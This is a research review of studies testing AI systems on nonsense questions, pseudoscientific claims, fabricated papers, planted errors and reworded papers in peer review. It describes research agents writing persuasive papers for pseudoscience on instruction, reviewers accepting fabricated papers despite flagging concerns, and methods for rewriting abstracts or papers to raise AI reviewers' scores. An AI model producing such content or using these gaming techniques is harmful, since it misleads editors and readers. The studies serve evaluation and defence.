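The critique also offers answer length as an explanation for the poor results with reasoning. Across 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings, more reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. More reasoning made Claude's answers slightly shorter on average and other models' answers longer. The judges must consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a model that objects and then writes at length tends to lose points.

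One of Orbis's examples is unconvincing, though. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question outright. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and answered it using several psychological theories. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second answer, but the part of that answer shown in the critique contains no objection to the question, and a user would have concluded that it made sense.

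The criticism affects the meaning of the scores more than the ranking. If those 194 responses counted as partial challenges, Anthropic's average would rise from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782. Bias among the judges does not explain Anthropic's lead either. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, and the GPT judge scored OpenAI's noticeably higher.

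Orbis accepts that a doubt is useless to a user if the model never expresses it clearly.

A more serious limitation for anyone choosing an AI reviewer is that all 100 BullshitBench questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. Pennycook and colleagues included meaningful sentences for comparison, but BullshitBench doesn't measure how often a model wrongly objects to sensible questions. A reviewer that often does this could reject sound papers because their ideas are unfamiliar.

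### Research agents and pseudoscientific claims

*PseudoBench* (June 2026), a study led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses a much longer task. It tests research agents, systems in which a language model plans work, runs code and writes a paper with little supervision. Each agent receives a pseudoscientific claim with some supposed evidence and must write a complete paper supporting the claim.

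The researchers collected claims from Wikipedia and from a Chinese forum for amateur theories. They kept 200 that no scientist would regard as open questions, in physics, mathematics, engineering, earth science, and consciousness and mysticism. One task is to invent a perpetual motion machine. GPT-5.4 scored each paper from 0 to 100 for quality, faithfulness to the original claim, and persuasiveness. "Resistance" is 100 minus the average of the three scores.

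| System | Underlying model | Quality | Loyalty to the claim | Persuasiveness | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 84.8 | 70.9 | 62.0 | 27.4 |
| EvoScientist | GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 26.9 |
| Nanobot | GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 21.5 |
| ResearchClaw | GPT-5.4 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 20.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 19.4 |
| ARIS | GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 77.6 | 18.6 |
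| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.3 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 |

A higher quality score lowers a system's resistance score, even if the paper debunks its claim. A debunking paper that scored 90 for quality and 0 for both loyalty and persuasiveness would have a resistance of only 70. OpenClaw's resistance of 27.4 therefore does not mean that it resisted 27.4% of the claims.

The systems very rarely refused a task outright. Five of the seven never did, OpenClaw refused 3% of the tasks, and Claude Code refused 4%. In between 1.5% and 13.4% of the remaining tasks, the systems wrote a paper but abandoned the claim in it, which the study calls an implicit refusal. They took an average of 3.5 to 14 minutes per paper.

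To check the AI judge, GPT-5.4, the researchers had one person score 100 of the papers from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, against the same criteria. The person's overall average was 79.3 and GPT-5.4's was 76.3. They agreed very closely on individual criteria, with a weighted kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Claude and Gemini models also agreed well with the person. But the person rated features such as invented data and misused terminology, so the check did not measure how many readers the papers would persuade.

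Claude Code had the lowest resistance of the agents tested, although Anthropic's models lead BullshitBench. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks used different versions of Claude and the other agents all ran on GPT-5.4. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a model that objects to nonsense in a chat will also object during a research task.

### Why jargon might persuade a model

One possible explanation is that companies train models to answer whatever people ask. Arena suggests that reasoning training makes this worse, because a model learns to put its effort into constructing an answer rather than questioning the problem. This would fit the BullshitBench results, but so would Orbis's answer-length explanation. Neither analysis varied model training.

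The 2023 study made one such comparison, testing Llama-2 with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. The version with this training rated every kind of statement as more profound. However, the comparison covers only one pair of old models, and Anthropic's later results suggest that training can also teach a model to object.

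Deference to the user is another possible explanation, and PseudoBench tests part of it directly. The original prompt told the agents to support the claim. When Codex was given the same 200 claims with a neutral prompt, its implicit refusals rose from 7% to 48.5%. The quality of the papers barely changed, but their persuasiveness fell by 54.5 points. Codex could therefore recognise many of the claims as unsupportable and had supported them because of its instructions.

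Both prompts contained the claim, so this is stronger evidence of obedience to an instruction than of deference to a premise. The study may be too harsh in counting the other 51.5% of the papers as supporting pseudoscience. A paper counted as an implicit refusal only if it received the lowest possible score for preserving the claim, so some of these papers could have weakened the claim considerably. Where Codex endorsed a claim without being told to, it may have deferred to the premise or failed to detect the error.

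Models may also have learned to treat a scientific style as a sign of quality, because equations, technical terms and references are probably more common in careful work than in careless work. Eriksson tested for this in people by adding an equation to a text and changing nothing else. None of the tests on models described here did the equivalent.

The profoundness ratings come fairly close to isolating the effect of style, because the models did not have to answer a question or support a claim. But they do not isolate it, because the researchers did not compare the nonsense with a plainer version of itself. In PseudoBench, agents preserved claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully (86 to 87 points) than claims about mathematics or mysticism (about 74). The study's explanation is that claims in the first group can draw on familiar formulas and experimental language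 and are not easy to refute. That is plausible, but the claims also differed in content. Experiments that change only the wording of a real paper, for instance to make it sound more confident, are a much better test of style.

The remedy depends on why an AI reviewer approves of nonsense. If it is deferring to its instructions, an editor may be able to fix much of the problem with a more neutral prompt, but that may do little if the reviewer has learned to treat style as evidence.

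### From a question to a whole paper

Models' deference to users should be less of a problem in peer review than in these tests. A user who asks how to divide profits between fonts and colours has assumed that the question makes sense, so the model has to contradict the user to say that it doesn't. An editor who asks for a review expects criticism and has not assumed that the paper makes sense. Some models that do badly on BullshitBench may therefore be better reviewers than their scores suggest.

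PseudoBench offers some support for this. GPT-5.4 was the model behind most of the agents that turned pseudoscience into polished papers. It also judged the papers, and it identified their invented data and misused terminology about as well as a person did. But the scoring instructions told it which faults to look for, whereas an AI reviewer at a journal does not know in advance that a paper is pseudoscientific.

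In other respects, a paper is harder to judge than a question. The fault in a BullshitBench question can usually be found within a sentence or two, whereas a paper may contain one faulty step in thousands of words of otherwise sound text. A reviewer also has to combine many judgments into a single score, so good writing and a thorough literature review can outweigh a fault that should lead to rejection. A model that pushed back on all 100 of Gostev's questions could therefore still recommend a coherent paper about an experiment that nobody ran.

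## Experiments with wholly fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, the main experiment on wholly fabricated papers, Jiang and colleagues had one language model invent machine-learning papers and three others review them. *BadScientist* won a best paper award at Agents4Science 2025, a conference with AI authors and reviewers, and later appeared at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology.

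The AI reviewers recommended more than half of the papers in some groups. The experiment provides much less evidence of why they did so, because it included no human reviewers and no AI-written papers about real experiments.

### How the experiment worked

GPT-5 proposed 25 topics, ranging from video generation to household robots. It then wrote four papers on each topic in each of six set-ups, 600 in total. For each paper, it made up results, created figures and tables from them, and wrote the text. The software kept only papers that compiled and had the expected sections, figures and references.

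Five of the six set-ups each used one strategy to make a paper more convincing: exaggerated improvements, favourable comparisons, a show of statistical rigour, polished presentation, or a proof with a hidden gap. The sixth combined all five. Since every paper used at least one of these strategies, the experiment cannot show how well a plainly written fabrication would have done. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that polish is good practice in legitimate work.

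The test was mild in one respect, because GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and could not revise a paper in response to their scores, as a real fraudster with access to an AI reviewer could. The researchers also ruled out hidden instructions to the reviewers.

Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper from its contents alone and scored it from 1 to 10. Each paper's final score was the average of the three.

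### Two thresholds for acceptance

Jiang and colleagues derived two thresholds from their 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions, which they chose to match the full set of submissions in human scores and outcomes:

- A threshold of 7 comes closest to reproducing the conference's own acceptance rate of 31.73%.
- A threshold of 6.667 is the lowest at which human reviewers had accepted an estimated half or more of the real papers with that score or a higher one.

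The estimate behind the second threshold applies to all papers at or above it as a group, so a paper that only just reaches 6.667 may have less than a one-in-two chance.

A one-point difference in one reviewer's score can decide whether a paper meets both thresholds or only the second. The average of three whole-number scores moves in steps of a third, so a paper with scores of 7, 7 and 7 meets the first threshold, while one with 7, 7 and 6 meets only the second.

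### What the reviewers accepted

The reviewers accepted papers with exaggerated improvements most often. They accepted 67.0% of these papers at a score threshold of 7 and 82.0% at 6.667, so 15 of the 100 scored exactly 6.667. For papers that combined all five strategies, the acceptance rates were 52.0% at the threshold of 7 and 69.0% at 6.667.

The conference's 31.73% is best compared with the 67.0%, because the lower threshold would let in more real papers too. Setting the threshold with only 200 papers adds some uncertainty. The researchers calculated that the acceptance rate for real papers could be off by up to 11 percentage points, which would still leave it far below 67%.

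These reviewers accepted fabricated papers about 2.1 times as often as genuine ones, so a conference that relied on them would have roughly doubled the odds that an accepted paper was fabricated, compared with accepting papers at random. If 2% of submissions were fabricated in this way, about 4% of accepted papers would be.

Published versions of Jiang and colleagues' abstract differ on the highest acceptance rate. The ACL's online record gives "up to 18%", while the preprint's abstract, text and results and the project page all give 82.0%. The NeurIPS 2025 listing gives no figure for it. A maximum of 18% contradicts the other results and is exactly the share of papers with exaggerated improvements that fell short of the lower threshold, so it is probably a slip.

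### Flagged papers that still score well

At least one of the three reviewers flagged an integrity concern in 39.5% of the papers with exaggerated improvements and 51.7% of those that combined all the strategies. Most of these flags came from o3, while GPT-4.1 usually flagged between 2% and 8% of papers.

Many of the flagged papers still received an accepting score from the model that had flagged them. Depending on the set-up, this happened with 26% to 52% of the papers that o3 flagged, 0% to 75% of those that GPT-4.1 flagged and 50% to 100% of those that o4-mini flagged. The last two ranges are based on very few papers. For example, GPT-4.1's 57.1% for the combined strategies is probably four papers out of seven, and o4-mini's 100% is probably about five out of five. The figures for o3 are more reliable because it flagged far more papers.

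A reviewer who finds some results surprisingly good but cannot check them might reasonably score the paper as written, even if that means accepting it, and attach a warning for an editor to follow up. Human reviewers with better evidence rarely combined a warning with an accepting score. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe an automated system that ran real machine-learning experiments and wrote 166 papers about them. Volunteer researchers with access to the code, logs and raw results wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. In 47 reviews they reported integrity problems with the paper, and only one of those 47 gave it an accepting score, compared with 49 of the other 235.

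The volunteers had instructions to check each paper's claims against its records, so they could often confirm problems that o3 could only flag as possible. Some may also have looked harder for problems in papers they already considered weak. The comparison therefore does not prove that people in o3's position would have lowered their scores.

Newer models show a similar gap between comments and scores. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested three Claude models from the 5.5 family on 60 real papers published after the models' training data ended. In one version of each paper, they changed five numbers in the text to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For the two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the typical difference between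 two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

This result also has an innocent explanation, since five inconsistent numbers could be typing errors and may deserve only a small penalty. The count also includes numbers quoted in a review's summary, which could repeat an error as a finding instead of objecting to it. The models' scores are much harder to defend when Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table. Opus lowered its score by about 6 points and Sonnet by about 2.5, while Haiku did not lower its score.

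### Two attempted remedies

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the reviewers more alert, testing them on 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions. The first remedy required each model to say in its usual review whether the paper was an AI fabrication and to quote evidence. The share of papers with at least one integrity flag rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. But the share that scored 7 or more also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%, and the share at the lower threshold rose from 37.0% to 58.0%.

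This may not be paradoxical, although the researchers call it that. A rate of 37.0% is impossible with 50 papers, because each paper counts for 2%, so the acceptance rates seem to cover all 100 papers, including the genuine ones. Some or even all of the 16 additional acceptances could have been genuine papers, in which case the remedy may have done no harm.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the original flags. In the main experiment, no group of fabricated papers had a flag rate above 51.7%. If the fabricated half of the test set was similar, the reviewers must have flagged about 63% of the genuine half to reach 57.3% overall. With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that papers flagged in an ordinary review were more likely to be fabricated.

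The second remedy dropped the review and asked only for a verdict on fabrication. The results for both remedies were as follows:

| Model | Task | Fabricated papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review and verdict | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Verdict only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and verdict | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Verdict only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
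| GPT-4.1 | Review and verdict | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Verdict only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Only o3's 67% is clearly better, since a guesser would quite often get 56 or 57 of 100 papers right. GPT-4.1 reached 50% in the first task by flagging nothing.

The wording of the task may have made it harder. The models had to detect AI-generated content using the labels "AI-Fabricated" and "Non-Fabricated", which conflate AI authorship with fabrication. A model could therefore have correctly detected that a language model had edited a real submission and still mislabeled the research as fabricated.

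### What a flag is worth when fabrication is rare

Half of the papers in the test set were fabricated. At a real conference the share would presumably be much smaller, and this changes the meaning of a flag. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 submissions are fabricated and that o3 performs as well as it did when it combined a review with a verdict:

- Of the 200 fabricated papers, it flags 81.6%, or about 163.
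- Of the 9,800 genuine papers, it flags 44.9%, or about 4,400.
- Of roughly 4,563 flagged papers, fewer than 4% are fabricated.

A flag from o3 would raise the probability that a paper is fabricated from 2% to about 3.6%, and no flag would lower it to about 0.7%. That could help an editor decide which papers to check first, provided the journal could check nearly half of all submissions. A flag would not justify an accusation. Half of the flags would be right only if o3 caught the same share of fabricated papers while flagging about 1.7% of genuine ones.

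Agents4Science had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, examine the software submitted with *BadScientist*. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates the risk as high, partly because the agent's knowledge was out of date and it mistakenly concluded that GPT-5, o3 and the other models did not exist. Its other main complaints were more reasonable. The submission contained no experimental results, which were on an external site, and no scripts for calculating the percentages in the paper.

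### The limit on reading text alone

When o3 misjudges a paper, it may have overlooked a clue, or the paper may not have contained one. A lack of clues limits the accuracy of any reader, and that limit is easy to derive.

Any detector that works from the text divides all possible papers into those it flags and those it passes. Let h be the share of fabricated papers it flags and f the share of genuine papers it flags. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

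½h + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(h − f)

The total variation distance between fabricated and genuine papers is the largest value of h − f that any rule for flagging texts could achieve. The best possible accuracy is therefore one half plus half this distance. The distance is 0 if every text is equally common among fabricated and genuine papers, and 1 if no text could occur in both groups.

Suppose 50% of fabricated papers and 20% of genuine ones report an enormous improvement, and the two groups are otherwise identical. The distance between them is 0.3. The best strategy is to flag every paper that reports an enormous improvement, which gives an accuracy of 65%, and no reader could do better, however intelligent or well trained.

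The method that exposed SCIgen papers compares word counts. For two texts of equal length, Labbé's formula gives the total variation distance between their word frequencies. SCIgen papers were easy to catch because their distance from real papers was large. If a fabricator imitated genuine papers perfectly, the distance would be 0, and any reader, human or AI, could only guess which papers were fake.

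Nobody knows the distance for papers written by current models, but any detector's results provide a minimum. For o3, h − f was 0.816 − 0.449, or about 0.37, so a perfect reader of the papers in *BadScientist* should reach at least 68% accuracy. The estimate is rough because it comes from only about 100 papers.

Tables alone may help reveal that a paper is fabricated. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) collected human-written papers on language technology and had GPT-4o fabricate others on similar topics. They then trained software to tell them apart using only the tables. The software compares how well a language model predicts a table's labels with how well it predicts the numbers. The fabricated tables tended to have conventional labels but unusual numbers, and the numbers were often too tidy, with repeated values and smooth progressions.

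The detector caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers while flagging 5.4% of the human-written ones, so the distance for that collection is at least 0.88. At the same false-positive rate, it caught only 21.8% of papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model that was not in its training data. With these rates, in the example with 10,000 submissions, it would flag about 44 papers correctly and 529 wrongly.

The detector gave a random GPT-5.2 paper a higher risk score than a random human-written one 88.3% of the time, so the drop does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.2's tables were almost indistinguishable from real ones. If h − f never exceeded d at any cut-off, this figure could be at most 1 − ½(1 − d)². The largest value of h − f was therefore at least 0.52, and a reader who used the best cut-off could be right at least 76% of the time with equal numbers of GPT-5.2 and human-written papers. Training the detector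 on GPT-5.2 papers might improve the results further.

These results weaken one of Jiang and colleagues' conclusions. Their detectors' poor performance reflects the limits of general-purpose models given a short instruction, not how much evidence the papers contained. *TAB-AUDIT* shares a weakness with *BadScientist* in that all of its genuine papers had human authors. The software may therefore have learned to recognise either numbers typed by a language model or the habits of AI-written tables. It might also flag an AI-written paper about a real experiment.

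Giving a reviewer the data or code along with the paper cannot make it harder to tell a fabricated paper from a real one, because the reviewer can ignore the extra material. But it helps only if the reviewer uses it. In one task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), AI agents reviewed a manuscript alongside a fabricated dataset in which all the results ended in identical decimal digits. Only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 noticed, while a different agent running on the same model did not.

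### The missing comparisons

Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers work "more as pattern matchers than critical evaluators" and are not ready to review research without human oversight. The acceptance rates support the warning about oversight, since a conference would be unwise to rely on reviewers that favor invented papers over real ones. It is much less certain that pattern matching explains those rates.

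No human reviewed the fabricated papers, so the experiment cannot show that AI reviewers are easier to fool than people. Human reviewers certainly miss some fabrications. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. As with the SCIgen papers, nobody knows how many other fabrications the reviewers caught. A false reference is also a much smaller fault than a false experiment, and reviewers may not think to check for it.

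Huang and colleagues tested three doctoral students in computer science with 25 fabricated tables and 25 real ones. The students did somewhat better than chance, judging a fabricated table more suspicious than a real one about 66% of the time. Three people are too few for a firm estimate, and they saw the tables without the surrounding papers.

A more serious gap is that *BadScientist* did not test AI-written papers about real experiments. Its fabricated papers differed from the ICLR submissions in at least two ways, since their results were invented and GPT-5 had written them. If AI reviewers favour GPT-5's prose or its choice of fashionable topics, they would also have favoured GPT-5 papers that described genuine research. The high acceptance rates would then reflect a bias towards AI writing, and a better fabrication detector would not remove that bias.

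*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored every submission. Human experts then reviewed the 79 submissions whose AI scores averaged at least 4.0. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, and Claude's by 1.09. However, the comparison covers only papers that the AI reviewers had already rated fairly highly, and it does not separate real results from invented ones.

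The *FARS* papers would make a better control group because their code and logs are public. Human reviewers reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they examined, including results they could not verify. But researchers could select papers whose results match the logs, mix them with fabricated papers on the same topics and give both to the same AI reviewers. Equal acceptance rates would mean that the reviewers could not detect fabrication but did not reward it either.

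OpenAI has also since replaced all three reviewer models, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (November 2026) still cites *BadScientist* as the evidence on whether AI reviewers detect fabricated papers.

The original acceptance rates are a poor guide to what a repeat would find. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty current models score submissions to ICLR 2027. On almost the same set of papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave accepting scores to 82%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, to 12%. OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 29%. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not make the two Claude versions' rates converge.

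Opus 5.5 would therefore probably accept far fewer fabricated papers than Opus 4.6, even if it were no better at recognising them. Severe reviewers can also give excellent work low ratings. Guo found that two recent OpenAI models gave award-winning papers one of the two lowest ratings on a four-point scale in 34 of 40 reviews.

A repeat would also need a model that would write the papers. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports on a test of 13 models with requests ranging from naive questions to outright fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once, but in longer conversations all the models helped with some requests. In a similar test by Anthropic with a stricter criterion, Claude Opus 4.6 produced usable fraudulent content about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for xAI's Grok-3. Fabricators can choose the most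 compliant model, so a repeat that used only the models that refuse most often would understate the problem.

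## Experiments that plant errors in real papers or change only their wording

Experiments that start from a real paper avoid many of the problems with using fabricated papers. The researchers change one thing, have an AI reviewer assess the paper before and after the change, and compare the reviews. The topic, the authors and most of the text stay the same, so any difference between the reviews must come from the change or from chance. In *BadScientist*, by contrast, the invented papers also had a different author from the real ones.

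Some experiments damage a paper's logic, which should make the review more negative, while others change only the style, which should make little difference. A system needs to pass both tests. A reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would be unaffected by style but useless at finding errors, and one that marked down every edited paper would seem to catch every error but would also penalise harmless changes such as British spelling.

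*Beyond Imitation* points out that planted errors have the advantage of being impossible to look up online, because nobody has written about them. But a system that found the original paper could still compare the two versions.

### Breaking the chain of reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych altered 133 papers that major conferences on AI and language technology had accepted. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first extracted each paper's chain of reasoning from results to conclusions to findings. It then broke one link in the chain and edited the text to match. There were three kinds of edit:

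| Edited part | What the edit does | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claims more than the conclusions support | A speech model beats text-only systems and earlier speech models | The model beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments did not produce | A training method raises accuracy by 5% | The method raises accuracy by 5%, and in some cases by 7% |
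| Result | Weakens or reverses a result so that it no longer supports the conclusion | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.907 | ChatGPT has a consistency score of 0.807 |

Other finding edits turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition on a claim.

This produced 391 damaged versions. For comparison, the researchers made 540 harmless ones, using the changes to spelling and layout, switches between active and passive voice, and small language mistakes. The harmless edits changed slightly more text on average than the damaging ones, so a reviewer that reacted only to the amount of change would not appear to have noticed the errors.

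Dycke and Gurevych ranked twelve review systems. Nine paired a general model with either a generic prompt or one that included a conference's guidelines. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and two from DeepSeek. The other three systems were TreeReviewer, which divided the work among several specialised model calls, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which had extra training on peer reviews.

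None of the twelve reacted significantly more to damaged logic than to harmless edits, whether measured by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments or the overall score.

This null result could also mean that the method is too crude to detect a good reviewer. To rule this out, the researchers simulated a good reviewer by paraphrasing existing reviews, adding a comment about the planted error and lowering the score. The method easily detected the simulated reviewer, whose reactions to planted errors and harmless edits differed by 1.7 standard deviations. The largest difference for a real system was 0.13.

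But the simulated reviewer caught every error, and its reviews probably varied less than real ones because they were paraphrases. When the researchers compared the real systems' reviews from before and after a harmless edit, only 27% to 57% of all the distinct points appeared in both, depending on the system. A system could therefore have caught one error in five without the averages showing it.

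Some of the planted errors were also debatable. The human annotators agreed only weakly on which edits damaged a paper's soundness (0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because edits such as inserting the word "significant" are ambiguous. A claim to beat "all existing models" is an exaggeration, but a reasonable reviewer might not lower a score for it. The experiment is good evidence that these systems, all now old, did not reliably penalise broken logic, though they may sometimes have noticed it.

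### A reviewer that keeps notes

In a later experiment, *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested several systems on altered versions of 115 papers from the same dataset. It counted an error as found if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses.

Their own system, ProReviewer, found 27%. Three systems that prompted a much larger model found 15% to 21%, and three others with extra training on reviews found 2%, 5% and 17%. These results fit the idea that averages can hide occasional catches, although the models were newer than most of those in the earlier experiment.

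At each step, ProReviewer chooses a section, table or equation of the paper to read and logs claims, open questions and observations. It marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and can change the label if it later reads something relevant. The final review must cite log entries for every strength or weakness it lists.

This seems to help most with exaggerated findings, which a reviewer can catch only by comparing distant parts of the paper. ProReviewer found 24% of them, while the three prompted systems each found 9% or 10%. For errors in conclusions, ProReviewer did no better than the best prompted system, at 27%.

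The system missed some errors, including inconsistent numbers and reversed causes. It recorded others in its log but left them out of the review, so better reading would not have prevented every miss. The log also contains mistakes. Two people checked 172 of the cited entries against the papers and found 87.2% of them faithful. Many of the unfaithful entries came from reading the wrong row or column of a table.

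### Tests with stronger models

The best models of 2026 find far more planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They chose papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, involving citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

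Six of the twelve systems they tested were single models, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. In astrophysics they found these shares of the errors:

| Model | Citations (long prompt) | Numbers (long prompt) | Mathematics (long prompt) | General (long prompt) | All errors (long prompt) | All errors (one-sentence prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
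| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% | 11.9% |

In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81.1% of the planted errors. Two small open models that other groups had trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

The long prompt tripled Gemini's detection rate but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Liu and Shah, consistent with the Gemini figures, that models did poorly when asked to review a paper as a whole and better when told to look for errors. Testing a model with a detailed checklist may therefore overestimate how many errors it would find in an ordinary review.

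Citation errors were hard to find in astrophysics because the reviewer has to know what the cited paper says. Skepthical, the research team's own system, retrieves the cited papers and found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Its advantage disappeared in machine learning, where three of the other systems found 58% to 60% of the citation errors, probably because their models had already learned the literature. Dycke and Gurevych had argued that AI reviewers did better in an earlier study partly because a model could catch many of the errors, such as a mistake in a well-known formula, from what it learned in training. The difference between the two fields supports their argument, at least for citations.

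A system that objected to everything would also have a high detection rate, so Zubeldia and colleagues checked the objections in reviews of the unaltered papers. The rate of mistaken objections was below 10% for most systems, and most of the mistakes concerned mathematics. AI judges made many of the decisions about whether an objection was mistaken, and they also decided which planted errors a review had caught. The judges nearly always agreed with one another about the planted errors, but the researchers compared their verdicts with a person's on only one paper.

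### Missing information

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found all the errors in his first attempt, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

In the harder version, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93, so different systems often miss different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about reporting every measure. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

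Litvak did not check whether the systems' other comments were correct. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper and seven for each planted error it found. An author may be happy to read that many comments on a draft, but an editor with hundreds of submissions would probably miss some of the important ones.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers 74 papers in eight fields, from mathematics to genomics. Litvak reports that its best configuration found 71.6% of the planted errors, and he considers this result very similar to his own.

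All these figures depend on which errors the researchers planted. Many can be found with little more than careful reading. For example, one edit in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but leaves the original number in the results. Errors that occur naturally may be harder to find. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), researchers took 100 good research proposals and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. The model they tested could detect these severe mismatches, but models were still too lenient towards subtler flaws in proposals that were weak to begin with. Models that detect 70% or 80% of planted errors are therefore likely to detect a smaller share of real ones.

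A high detection rate is also compatible with the null result from 2025. The later experiments used newer models and checked whether a review mentioned an error, while Dycke and Gurevych checked whether the review as a whole became more critical. A review can quote an error and still barely lower the score, as happened in Nguyen and Bagci's tests.

### Rewriting a whole paper

Baumann and colleagues tested whether cosmetic rewriting could raise scores. They gave a language model each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, along with an AI review of the paper, and told it to earn a higher score without new experiments. They tested all 24 combinations of four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three AI reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

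The mean score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25 and required no human work. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with every reviewer.

The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that models prefer their own writing. Claude did not rewrite any of the papers, so the experiment cannot show whether Claude would also prefer its own writing, or whether GPT models are easier to sway.

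An average gain of 0.45 would not get a bad paper accepted, but it could matter for the many submissions to a selective conference that fall close to the acceptance threshold. If all authors rewrote their papers this way, the advantage would mostly cancel out and the papers would become more alike. The rewritten introductions and abstracts were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were.

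### Rewriting only the abstract

Changing only a paper's abstract can raise the score an AI reviewer gives it. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program that wrote alternative abstracts and kept those that an AI reviewer scored more highly. They left the rest of each paper unchanged. The program used three strategies: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution.

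The main test used 80 papers that conferences had rejected, half written by people and half by AI systems. The abstract made up only about 3.5% of the text. A rewrite counted as a success if it raised the average score from eight AI reviews by a statistically significant amount. For about 38% of papers, the best of the three strategies succeeded. Random variation in the reviews would produce a success for at most about 15% of papers, even with three attempts each, so most of the effect is probably real.

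For papers on which the method succeeded, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the scores of the other papers did not change on average, the gain across all 80 would be roughly 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT, about the same as from rewriting whole papers.

The rewritten abstracts also worked on other models and with other review prompts, although less often. A fraudulent author would therefore not need to know which system a conference uses. Averaging several AI reviews would not solve the problem either, because two of the strategies made a paper's scores both higher and more consistent.

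The success rate was more than 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and less than 30% for borderline ones. Li and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are especially unstable when they rate a paper poorly. Part of the difference could be regression to the mean, since a paper whose first scores were low by chance will tend to score higher the next time, regardless of its abstract.

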